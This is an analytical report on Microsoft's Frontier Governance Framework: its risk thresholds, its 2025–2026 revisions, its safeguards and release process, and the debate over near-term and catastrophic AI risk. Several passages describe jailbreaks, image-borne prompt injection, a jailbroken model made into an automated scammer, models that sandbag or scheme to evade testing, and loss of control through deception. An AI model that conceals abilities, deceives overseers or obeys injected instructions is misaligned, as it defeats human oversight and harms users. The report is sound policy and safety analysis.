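| High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert on a novel threat, or to someone with a general science education on a known one | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium-skilled attacker who wants to cause severe disruption or destruction | Completes several days' worth of general work and corrects complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding at an expert's level |
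| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful uplift on a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or lets well-resourced experts defeat hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost, greatly speeding it up |

For weapons, the ratings depend on the user's skill and the novelty of the threat. Helping an expert with a known weapon is rated medium because the expert could probably manage without the model. Giving the same help to someone with only a general science education is rated high because many more people have that level of training.

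The autonomy thresholds are the easiest to test, since staff can time people on a set of tasks and then give the same tasks to the model. The others depend on the phrase "meaningful uplift", which Microsoft does not define. An uplift evaluation might give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet. If 10% of the internet group and 25% of the model group complete a harmless stand-in for a weapons task, reviewers cannot tell from the framework whether the difference is meaningful. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because the science of testing is still young and because such thresholds can fit different models. This flexibility means that two careful reviewers could rate the same result differently.

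A model can also receive the low rating for weapons either because it knows nothing useful or because its developers trained it to refuse. An attacker can sometimes get around a refusal, so the rating is only reliable if staff have tried hard to do the same. The elicitation work should address this if staff do it before assigning the rating.

Models rated low or medium follow the ordinary rules of the earlier program. High and critical ratings carry the same stated requirement for release, "further review and mitigations". The two ratings differ mainly in how closely Microsoft must guard the model.

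The two tracked capabilities added in 2026, loss of control and harmful manipulation, have no thresholds. Loss of control is a model's ability to undermine human oversight, by deception or other means, to the point where people can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down. Harmful manipulation is the ability to distort people's beliefs or behaviour strategically and at scale. For both, Microsoft says it is still researching how to test a model before release and how much risk to accept. It bans customers from using its generative AI services to intentionally misinform or manipulate people.

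Without thresholds, staff cannot rate these capabilities low, medium, high or critical, as the framework's procedure requires. Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A passage of the Code quoted by METR goes further than Microsoft's framework by calling for measurable risk tiers for every systemic risk that a developer identifies, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

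The state laws give Microsoft more latitude. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" defining its thresholds, and Microsoft could argue that describing its ongoing research is enough. New York's law is stricter and requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subject. Both laws specifically name a model escaping its developer's control as a way it could cause a catastrophe, and Microsoft's framework has no threshold for that risk.

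### Safeguards, release and the promise to pause

Every model that enters the screening gets basic security protection, and models with higher ratings get more. A high rating requires defences against most cybercrime groups and against insiders. Microsoft encrypts the model's weights, limits who can access them, adds several layers of protection in case one fails, and has testers try to steal the weights.

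For a model with a critical rating, Microsoft promises its highest level of security but acknowledges that the methods need further work. It expects to use tamper-resistant workstations and to limit the speed of connections between the model weights and the outside world. At one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need almost twelve days to copy a one-terabyte file, which would give security staff time to notice.

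Microsoft bases a model's security on its rating before safeguards are applied, because many safeguards stop working when someone steals the weights. A thief can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and Microsoft can no longer monitor its use.

The safety measures control what people can do with a released model. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, and Microsoft may first offer it to a small group of trusted users. Microsoft also gives customers documents on the model's limits and test results. These might name tasks that the model reliably fails but would have to perform to receive a high rating. Staff watch for abuse and investigate serious incidents. Once the state laws apply to a model, the developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. In both states, it must tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives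 are in immediate danger.

Staff then rate the model again with the safeguards in place. If any rating is still high or critical, they add more safeguards and rate it again. Once every rating is medium or low, they send a recommendation to the executive officers or delegates who decide on release. Staff must argue that the safeguards are adequate, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release the model securely. The officers or delegates also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find the model's full abilities. Microsoft does not say how senior a delegate must be, or whether a delegate may come from the business unit that wants to release the model.

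This approval covers deployment, and the framework describes no equivalent for heavy use of a model inside Microsoft. California and New York both expect a developer to review its safeguards before using a frontier model extensively in-house. The omission matters most for autonomy, because a model that automates AI research could speed up Microsoft's development long before customers have access to it.

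Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until better safeguards exist. Pausing development matters because someone could steal a dangerous model, or the model could cause harm inside the company, before its release. But Microsoft does not say who would declare the pause, how long staff could keep trying new safeguards before they had to stop, or whether a pause would remove a model that customers already use.

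The state laws could give this promise some force, because both require a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes. This duty applies to Microsoft only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. From January 2027, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for a company of Microsoft's size, and the laws also give developers a reason to word their frameworks vaguely, since a vague promise is harder to break.

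### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's 2026 transparency report says that the revision made its practices clearer and that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". But the framework's change log lists a new scope and a new schedule for repeat testing, which are harder to reconcile with that claim. Both documents could be accurate if staff were already following the new rules before Microsoft published them, though Microsoft's public commitments changed either way.

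| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models to screen | Models that Microsoft is optimizing for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any with over 10^26 FLOP of initial training | Models under the frontier rules of applicable laws, and heavily fine-tuned models | Mixed |
| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | Defined | Not defined | Looser |
| Screening before release | Three points | Four, with one added after later training | Tighter |
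| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change to the model's risks | Mostly looser |
| Tracked capabilities | Three | Five, two of them without thresholds | Tighter, but incomplete |
| Outside evaluators | Involved "as appropriate" | Microsoft commits to engaging them, and internal experts independent of the developers decide when | Tighter |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Looser |
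| Publishing changes | At the time of adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days for all material revisions | Tighter |
| Automated chain-of-thought monitoring | Mentioned as an option | Not mentioned | Looser |

The 2026 rules cover some models that the 2025 rules missed, and leave out others that the 2025 rules covered. If Microsoft trained a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and did not expect it to reach the frontier, the 2025 rules would not have required screening, but the 2026 rules would cover the model because of the European threshold. If a more efficient method produced a leading software engineering model with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, Microsoft's expectations for the model would have triggered screening in 2025. The 2026 rules would not cover it unless the Commission designated it or another law applied.

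Legal thresholds have the advantage that outsiders can check them, at least where a developer discloses its compute. Under the old rule, whether a model needed screening often depended on Microsoft's own opinion of it. But Microsoft had also promised to revisit its compute trigger as training methods improved, and that task now falls mostly to legislators and regulators. If they raised a threshold or repealed a law, fewer models would need screening, without any decision by Microsoft.

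Because material changes now trigger the deeper assessment, it could happen sooner. If Microsoft lets customers fine-tune a model a month after release, staff must reassess it then, whereas under the old schedule they could wait. The new rule is weaker when the model stays the same but people find better ways to use it. For example, a new method of linking several copies together might make an old model much more useful to an attacker. The six-monthly screening might reveal this, but it uses general benchmarks and does not directly test for weapons or cyberattack capabilities.

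The longer interval between reviews of the framework matches the yearly minimum in the California and New York laws, though Microsoft could have kept its six-month schedule under both. Microsoft had earlier promised an "explicit discussion" of possible improvements, so the absence of a revised text in August 2025 does not mean that it broke that promise.

The 2025 version listed automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, among the methods that Microsoft used "as appropriate". Software can search this reasoning for signs that a user is planning an attack or that the model is trying to deceive someone. Microsoft removed the reference in the 2026 revision, which also added loss of control, the risk for which a record of the model's reasoning would probably be most useful. The change log gives no reason for the deletion, and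 Microsoft may still do this monitoring, since the 2026 text does not rule it out.

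## The case that the earlier program prepared Microsoft for frontier risk

Several of Microsoft's leaders have argued that the earlier program gave the company a head start. In February 2023, when Microsoft launched the new Bing, Brad Smith wrote in *Meeting the AI moment* that "we're not starting from scratch" and that the company would "call upon the past six years of work". That spring, Natasha Crampton wrote in a post for Microsoft that people often asked her, "How well placed are you to meet this moment?" She answered by describing the leadership council, champions and staff the company already had. In Microsoft's 2025 transparency report, she and Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice president, wrote that almost a decade of investment had left the company "well prepared to comply" with new AI laws.

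Those statements concern generative AI or regulation in general. Microsoft applies the claim to severe risks in the framework's section on integrated governance. It describes a single approach to identifying, measuring and reducing risks across all its AI, and says its work on the tracked capabilities benefits from the broader program.

### Why an early start might help

The first argument is that the earlier program gave Microsoft a head start. Microsoft published version 2 of the Standard in 2022, five or six years after forming Aether. In 2021 it expected the Standard alone to be a "multi-year effort". Staff began testing GPT-4 within months of version 2's publication. If Microsoft had started only then and worked at the same pace, it would have reached the same point in 2027 or 2028. A company in a hurry could probably go faster, especially if it copied others, but it would still have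 to find experienced reviewers and persuade engineers to accept their decisions while products were waiting to launch.

The argument also holds that the same bodies can handle very different risks. Whatever the harm, someone has to notice it, specialists have to examine it, a senior person has to decide what to do, and staff have to watch the product after release. Eric Horvitz's website describes the definition of a sensitive use as "remarkably stable" since Aether's first year, although the technology under review has changed enormously. The argument requires that the company already know who will receive test results and who can hold back a release, not that an expert on biased speech recognition be able to judge a test about viruses.

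If so, a company can address a new risk by hiring the right experts and adding tests and thresholds, without changing its reporting lines, training or records of past decisions.

Finally, a company that waits may have to build its whole program under pressure, while competitors are releasing products and its own sales staff are asking for the model. Rules written under those conditions would be more likely to suit the launch schedule. Smith wrote that advances Microsoft had expected around 2033 would arrive in 2023, and a company that can misjudge the timing by a decade cannot count on having a quiet period to prepare. Supporters of this view can also cite Microsoft's software security program as a precedent for starting early.

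### GitHub Copilot and GPT-4 before release

Some of the best evidence comes from Aether's "Laser studies", which are long studies of single new technologies. Experts look at what a technology can do and how it might cause harm, then recommend immediate safeguards and longer-term research. Aether shares the results with senior leadership. It commissioned Laser studies of GPT-4 and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. According to Eric Horvitz's website, both product teams received guidance months before general release.

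Crampton described the early work on GPT-4 to the journalist Alice Chambers: "Straightaway we assembled a group of testers." The testers worked with the raw model, before anyone had added further safeguards, and tried to get harmful answers from it. OpenAI used the findings to develop the model, and Microsoft used them to design safeguards and automated tests for Bing.

Microsoft's reviewers already had a lot of experience when the GPT-4 tests began in the summer of 2022. Microsoft counted over 600 Sensitive Uses cases between July 2019 and May 2023, almost 150 of them after June 2022, so the reviewers had received about 450 by that summer.

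The GPT-4 work shows that Microsoft could assemble experts quickly and get their findings to the people building the product. It is weaker evidence of readiness for severe risks. Smith's examples of the testers' findings were "well-known risks", namely that the model could repeat stereotypes and make up convincing falsehoods. A team that is good at finding those problems could still fail to recognise dangerous advice about a pathogen.

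A joint board with OpenAI dealt more directly with frontier risk. In a submission to the British government, Microsoft (2023) said that the two companies had established the processes of their Deployment Safety Board in 2021, "well ahead of regulation". They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's release. Staff used Microsoft's Standard and OpenAI's experience to prepare papers for the board on how they had found, measured and reduced the risks. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of GPT-4 as used in a product.

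Microsoft was therefore helping to run reviews triggered by a model's abilities well before it published the framework in 2025, and its staff relied on the Standard to prepare those reviews. This is probably the strongest evidence for the argument. However, Microsoft's account of the board does not give the trigger levels or the outcome of any review, so an outsider cannot tell how demanding the board was.

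### A red team that predates generative AI

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018, four years before the company's staff began testing GPT-4. He recruited security specialists, who looked for ordinary software flaws and tried evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. In a well-known example, researchers altered an image of a panda so that an image recognition system labelled it a gibbon. In 2020, according to Microsoft, the company worked with the research organisation MITRE and others on a public framework for understanding attacks on AI. The same year it released Counterfit, a tool that automates security tests of AI systems.

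Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi of the Aether team was leading researchers who studied whether generative AI could harm people through misuse or through flaws its developers had overlooked. In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, an article for Microsoft's news site, Ray writes that the two groups joined forces and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. Before the new Bing launched, dozens of security and responsible AI experts spent hundreds of hours looking for its weaknesses.

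Siva Kumar told Ray that the team's recipe for success was "not to wait for the forces of change to push up, but to anticipate". But he wrote in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that GPT-4 took his staff by surprise. The tools, list of known failures and procedures they had built "did not work", and "we had to start all over again". They even had to reconsider who the attackers were, because people with little technical skill could now cause harm by typing ordinary sentences.

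The team has since recruited experts in subjects including bioweapons. Siva Kumar wrote that before a foundation model reaches customers, his staff make sure it will not, for example, explain how to spread botulinum toxin through the air. IT Brief UK reports that Microsoft has also launched an alliance with 18 universities to expand red-team research into priority risks.

Siva Kumar's account supports the claim that an institution can outlast the risks it was built for. In 2022 Microsoft already had a team attacking new AI systems, and that team found out early that its methods were out of date. But his account also suggests that "adding tests" can take most of the effort. Having a team already may save a company years of setup, but the team may still have to invent its tests from scratch.

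### What the team learned from 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team ran over 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Microsoft counted 67 operations in 2024, so if both figures use the same definition, most of this work was probably done that year. An existing team had greatly increased its output as the company released more AI products.

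The team uses the same method for many kinds of harm. It starts with the damage a system could do, given the system's abilities and where people will use it, then works backwards to how an attacker or an ordinary user might cause that damage. For each attack, the team records whom it was imitating, what steps it took, which weakness it exploited and what resulted. It could use this template for a leak of private data or for instructions to make a weapon.

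Some of the lessons apply directly to frontier models. Larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family generally followed instructions better, which may make them easier to jailbreak, or prompt in ways that bypass their safety training. Larger models also tend to contain more information about weapons and cyberattacks, while a small one may contain too little to need testing. The models with the most dangerous information may therefore also be the easiest to jailbreak.

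Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that one AI model can judge fairly well whether another's answer contains hate speech, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where only a specialist can judge the answer accurately. The team brought in specialists for several operations. Microsoft's automated tests, which let it check many ordinary products, are therefore least dependable for some of the risks the framework covers.

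The paper includes five case studies:

| System | What the team did | Closest tracked capability |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads text and images | Placed malicious instructions on an image; the model often complied, though it usually refused typed requests | Unclear; the team sought content that could aid illegal activities |
| Large language model | Jailbroke the model and connected it to speech software to create an automated scammer | Harmful manipulation |
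| Chatbot | Played the part of users in distress, including some who expressed an intention to harm themselves | None |
| Image generator | Requested people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving a gender, sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand | None |
| Video-processing application | Used a malicious video file to exploit an outdated component and reach internal resources | None; the team attacked the application and did not use AI to attack others |

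None of the five explicitly addresses weapons, advanced autonomy or using a model to carry out a cyberattack. In its summary of the paper, Microsoft (2025) lists "dangerous capabilities" as one of four types of scenario in the case studies, but its example, generating hazardous content, is broad.

The scam demonstration is the strongest support for the argument, because the team published it a year before Microsoft added harmful manipulation to the framework. It showed that someone could build an automated scammer from a language model and readily available tools. It did not measure how many people would fall for the scam, or whether a model could distort beliefs on a large scale, which is the risk the framework describes.

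In January 2025, a month before Microsoft published the framework, Bullwinkel and colleagues listed how to probe models for persuasion, deception and self-replication as an open question. Deception and self-replication both matter for loss of control.

The case studies may not be typical of the team's work. Microsoft has good reason to keep the details of weapons-related tests private, and Siva Kumar's column indicates that his staff do test for such dangers. The paper is good evidence that Microsoft has an experienced team with an adaptable method, but little evidence of how well that team can assess catastrophic risk.

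### What the argument predicts

If the earlier program did prepare Microsoft, the framework should have been clear from its first version about who decides on a release, who checks the evidence and how staff can raise concerns, because Microsoft had been dealing with those matters since 2019. The argument would be weaker if the framework were vaguer on these points than the policies of developers that had no such program.

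If the earlier program prepared Microsoft for frontier risk, the company should also have adopted new tests quickly, but the early signs are mixed. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) lists the company's actions in the three months after its July 2023 commitments to the White House. Microsoft enlarged its AI Red Team, linked the Standard to the process its engineers follow to build secure software, and helped to found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on frontier AI safety. It also told the British government that it was preparing for outside experts to test any highly capable new models it might train, including for dangers related to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

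However, OpenAI was already drafting its own policy on severe risks in October 2023, 16 months before Microsoft published the framework. Microsoft had less need of one while OpenAI was training the most capable models in Microsoft's products. That reason does not apply to the MAI models, which Microsoft trains itself, so the tests it ran on them are a better check of this prediction. Another check is how quickly Microsoft turns its research on loss of control and harmful manipulation into thresholds that staff can apply, which should not take long if the argument is right.

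The most demanding prediction is that Microsoft will keep to its decisions when they are expensive. Reviewers with years of experience and access to senior leaders should be able to delay, restrict or stop a product that a business team wants to sell. Testing this requires records of what Microsoft did after reviewers asked for something that would cost money or take time. Counts of completed reviews are not enough, nor are cases in which the safer choice also helped sales.

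## The case that catastrophic risk needs a different capacity

A company can be good at reviewing its products for present-day harm and still be unable to judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon. According to this argument, work on catastrophic risk requires different evidence, tests and specialists, and years of ordinary product review provide few of them. Much of the argument comes from people who have compared AI with aviation and nuclear power. Some researchers reply that disasters and everyday harms often have the same causes, and that a company needs many of the same habits to prevent both.

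### Products in use and models in an attacker's hands

Reviewers in Microsoft's earlier program start from a product's intended use. With Smart Impression, the radiology tool, they could picture a doctor, a draft report and a patient, and ask what might go wrong. They also consider misuse, but usually of a particular product. The triggers for a Sensitive Uses review concern injury to an individual.

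A general-purpose model can be used in many settings, so staff who assess it for catastrophic risk start from the attacker, as in the risk models that Microsoft's framework requires. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends two methods from nuclear power and aviation for mapping the steps that lead to a disaster. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the failures that could cause it.

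Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, would then have experts estimate the probability of each step. In one of their examples, security experts decide which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points, and the model is then tested on those tasks. Someone who has spent years measuring error rates in speech recognition would not know which tasks to choose.

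Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives a reason to start from the setting in which AI is used. Dobbe works in system safety, which studies how accidents arise from people, rules and machines acting together. The reliability of one component doesn't determine whether the whole system is safe. A government can use reliable facial recognition to persecute a minority, while pilots can fly safely with weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong because they also have live measurements and training for sudden changes. If safety depends on the whole system, nobody can establish it by testing a model alone, and Microsoft's older practice of studying a product in use is a better foundation than a set of model scores.

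This reply works against any company that treats a test result as proof of safety, but it is less convincing where nobody controls the setting in which a model is used. Once someone has stolen a model's weights, what the model can do matters more than the product Microsoft designed around it. A system analysis of a weapons plot also needs someone who understands weapons. Dobbe's paper also gives Microsoft little reassurance, since it argues that many safety-critical jobs should probably not use general-purpose AI at all.

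### Learning from accidents

Present-day harms, such as speech recognition that works better for some speakers than others, happen often enough for a company to learn from them. Aviation and other dangerous industries also improved gradually by learning from accidents.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), another SaferAI study, explains why this may not work for frontier AI. Some harms could be irreversible or global, such as a pandemic someone starts with AI's help, so there might be no chance to apply the lesson. Models may also gain abilities faster than developers can build safeguards, and competition rewards companies for moving quickly.

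A company that cannot wait for an accident has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to adopt a similar limit, ideally set by a regulator. Their example is a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, and none reached 25% for defining such a limit.

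The limit then determines how strong the safeguards must be. In an invented example from Campos and colleagues, a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking problems must have a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They acknowledge that nobody can yet connect test scores to real-world probabilities with much confidence. They also recommend that developers do most of this work before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and a launch date puts pressure on everyone. Microsoft's earlier program was similar in its timing, at least, since reviewers had to approve an impact assessment before development began.

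Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue that developers should learn from real cases. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The person supervising the car was looking at a phone, and managers rarely checked the recordings they had of drivers' behavior. The human safeguard also failed in a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, when the driver could have overridden the car's automation but relied on it too heavily to react.

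The lesson from Uber applies fully to catastrophic risk. Excellent weapons tests are useless if managers do not read the results, and a company that has spent years getting staff to report problems and act on them has an advantage. The scores from Stelling and colleagues fit this view. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on every point would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing risk. One interpretation they offer is that companies can copy governance from other industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so they are weaker evidence of what staff do.

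Uber's investigators had a crash to study, but real cases are less help with a disaster that has never happened. Raji and Dobbe also describe a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson system, which shows how hard it is to develop a tool without good cases. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer on evidence from 55 patients, only four of whom had that disease, Watson did not change its recommendations. A Texas cancer centre had invested $62 million in the project, which closed without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on patients. Testers who use harmless stand-ins for weapons work have a similar problem, because they cannot check their substitute against actual weapons work.

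### What nine clean years can show

The lack of past disasters also limits what a company can conclude from its own record. Aether was at work by 2017, so the earlier program had run for about nine years by 2026. Even if no Microsoft AI product contributed to a catastrophe in that time, the company could draw only limited conclusions from it.

If disasters happen independently at a steady average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). At a rate of 1% a year, the chance of nine years without a disaster is e^(−0.09), or about 91%. A company running that risk would very probably have no disasters in that time, and so would a company with a tenth of the risk.

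| True yearly rate of disaster | Chance of nine years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 33% | 5% |

Someone who began by thinking that annual catastrophe rates of 0.1% and 1% were equally likely should, after nine years without a catastrophe, put the chance of the lower rate at only 52%.

The same formula gives the highest rate compatible with the record. The usual 95% confidence standard rules out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−9λ) equal to 0.05 gives a λ of about 3/9, or 0.33, so nine clean years rule out only rates above about one disaster every three years.

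This shortcut, dividing three by the number of trials or years, is called the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Engineers can also use it to work out how much testing they need. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 1% a year would take about 300 years of operation without a failure, added up across identical units.

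*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), which applies the formula to space habitats, warns against adding up time from designs that are not comparable or from facilities that could fail together. Microsoft would face both problems if it tried to reach 300 years quickly by adding up the years its many products have been in use. A transcription tool from 2019 could not have helped anyone make a weapon, so its years without incident are not evidence about a model released in 2026. Many newer products share an underlying model, so one weakness could affect them all.

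Even without those problems, counting products would not help much. Microsoft has handled over 1,900 Sensitive Uses cases since 2019. If every one had led to a product and none to a catastrophe, the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe, by the rule of three, would be 0.16% per case. With 450 new cases a year, that still allows about 0.7 catastrophes a year.

A limit this high cannot justify releasing a model. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which discusses whether a particle collider could cause a disaster, proposes asking whether people would go ahead if the true risk equaled the upper limit. Physicists had calculated a limit of one in 50 million over ten years for the collider, and the paper disputes that even this was enough on its own. By this test, nobody would accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe each year. The one-in-three limit does not show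 that Microsoft's risk is high, since zero risk would also produce a clean record.

Common harms are easier to measure. If a chatbot insults the user in one of every 10,000 conversations, a million conversations should produce about 100 insults. A careful search that found none would be strong evidence that the problem was much rarer than that. Over the same years, Microsoft can therefore gather good evidence that it has reduced a common harm but almost none about a rare one.

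Those who see the risks as continuous have a good answer to part of this argument. As *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* notes, the alternative to 300 years without a failure is to break a rare failure into smaller hazards, check that breakdown, and combine it with strong earlier evidence. Many of the smaller failures behind a catastrophe happen often, so staff can measure how often jailbreaks work, how long abuse goes unnoticed, and how often someone gains unauthorized access. The earlier program and Microsoft's security teams already collect some of this information.

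Combining the numbers is harder because the failures may not be independent. Suppose an attacker must get past a model's training to refuse and then past a separate filter, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the attacker succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If the same disguised wording defeats both, the attacker could succeed as often as once in 100. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* gives the same warning about habitats, where one source of contamination could use up the safety margin and also slow repairs.

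The earlier program's data can help estimate catastrophic risk, but only after someone has correctly listed the steps to a catastrophe and worked out which ones could fail together. Microsoft has no data on some of those steps, such as growing or spreading a pathogen, and needs specialists for them.

### Models that hold back in tests

Unlike a team testing speech recognition, testers of frontier models cannot always assume that the software is performing as well as it can. Stelling and colleagues list two ways in which an advanced model could undermine its developer's precautions: sandbagging, in which it conceals a dangerous ability, and scheming, in which it gets around restrictions on its use. So a low score might mean that the model lacks an ability or that it has the ability but did not show it.

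Campos and colleagues argue that beyond some level of ability, tests for dangerous skills are no longer enough, and the developer needs positive evidence that a model that could cause great harm will not do so. For instance, researchers might measure how much of the model's internal workings they can explain. When Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that gave strong assurance for large language models.

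However, doubts about testing are common to both kinds of work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which mostly studies harms to people now, and AI safety, which mostly tries to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. It looked closely at 163 papers that dealt seriously with both fields. About three-quarters of these, in roughly equal shares from each field, discussed what evidence a claim about safety needs. One ethics paper criticized the lack of any definition, in many benchmarks, of what is being measured. A safety paper found that a tool for detecting whether a model treats a sentence as true might only be detecting the word "not" or something similarly simple.

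Microsoft's own measurement researchers have found the same sort of weakness in common tests, and their scepticism should be useful for frontier models. But while better questions can fix a badly designed benchmark, they may do nothing about a model that detects a test and underperforms. Testers then have to retrain the model to bring out what it can do, or examine its internal workings, and the objection is right that ordinary product review gives them little practice at either.

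### Disasters that build up slowly

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a catastrophe arrives suddenly, which Kasirzadeh (2024) questions in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential catastrophe is one that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Most discussions are about a "decisive" version, in which a superintelligent machine escapes human control. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" version, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an ordinary shock brings it down.

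In the paper's main example, set in 2040, faked videos have destroyed trust in the news, governments watch their citizens constantly, criminals can break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, people no longer believe official instructions, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society without these earlier problems might have survived the blackout. Kasirzadeh concludes that treating social and existential risks as separate is "epistemically unsound".

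If this is right, Microsoft's reviewers have addressed some causes of catastrophe whenever they have limited surveillance or impersonation since 2017. The reply shows that the two categories overlap. It also exposes a gap in both of Microsoft's processes. Reviewers of sensitive uses judge one product or deal at a time, and the framework applies to one model at a time, so neither process is designed to detect many small harms adding up across an economy. Kasirzadeh suggests a network of bodies that would watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

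The 2040 story shows how harms could combine, but Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely that is and calls for computer simulations to develop the idea. Kasirzadeh also accepts that decisive risks need centralised controls, like those on nuclear weapons, and that existing ethical frameworks would need extra components to deal with catastrophe. A biological attack could kill huge numbers of people even in a society with no history of AI-related harm. The accumulative theory therefore adds a second route to disaster without reducing the need for weapons specialists.

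### The dispute over near-term and long-term risk

An older dispute about which AI risks deserve attention underlies these arguments. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a complaint from each side. Critics of AI safety argue that speculation about future disasters diverts money and talent from people AI is harming now, many of them in marginalised groups. Critics of AI ethics say that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to act on.

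The two groups rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one group, while 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the groups. This suggests that a company cannot expect someone it hired for one field to know the other. It does not prove that the problems differ in kind, because funding, training and hostility could also keep people apart, and Roytburg and Miller regard the fields as complementary.

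Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's findings also support this. None of the 59 papers they identified as combining the concerns of both fields dealt with making models robust against attack, while about a fifth of the papers that addressed only one field did. The combined work was mostly about values and governance.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) accept that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" can be useful but argue that people give them too much weight. They say the labels conflate four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. For example, an algorithm in use today might create inequality that lasts for generations, so the technology is near-term but its effects are long-term.

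They are right that the two labels alone are a poor way to divide the work. Microsoft wrote its frontier framework for models it expects to release, so biological weapons are now a near-term concern for the company. But the objection rests on two of the four matters they separate, certainty and extremity. A bioweapon attack is hard to predict and extremely severe under either label, and the calculation about nine clean years still applies.

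Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas take a more practical approach, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises. They propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. One employee might want a good incident-reporting system because chatbots upset vulnerable users, and another because reports could reveal an attempt to make a weapon. The two employees can build it together without settling which danger matters more.

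That works for procedures that serve both purposes, as much of Microsoft's earlier program does, but not for a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices handle pathogens, which has little value to a team worried about biased hiring software. Somebody has to decide whether the study is worth its cost, and whether the next specialist the company hires should be an expert in discrimination or in pathogens.

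## What the frontier framework took from the earlier program

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework has several sources. Its process for executive approval of models and much of its testing closely resemble those of the earlier program. Its risk levels and promise to pause resemble other developers' policies and the Seoul commitments. Since February 2026, laws on frontier AI have largely determined which models Microsoft screens. The framework has no counterpart to the panel of specialists that hears difficult Sensitive Uses cases, and Microsoft lost points for gaps of this kind in the most detailed outside study of the framework.

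### Comparing the documents

Microsoft explains only the 2026 revision in its change log. The other attributions below are inferences from similar wording and from which practice came first. The quotations in the table come from the framework's 2026 text.

| Element | Words in the framework | Likeliest origin |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Screens models "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws" | Law |
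| Risk identification | "open-ended red teaming, research, horizon scanning" | Earlier program for the methods; other developers and law for the list of dangers |
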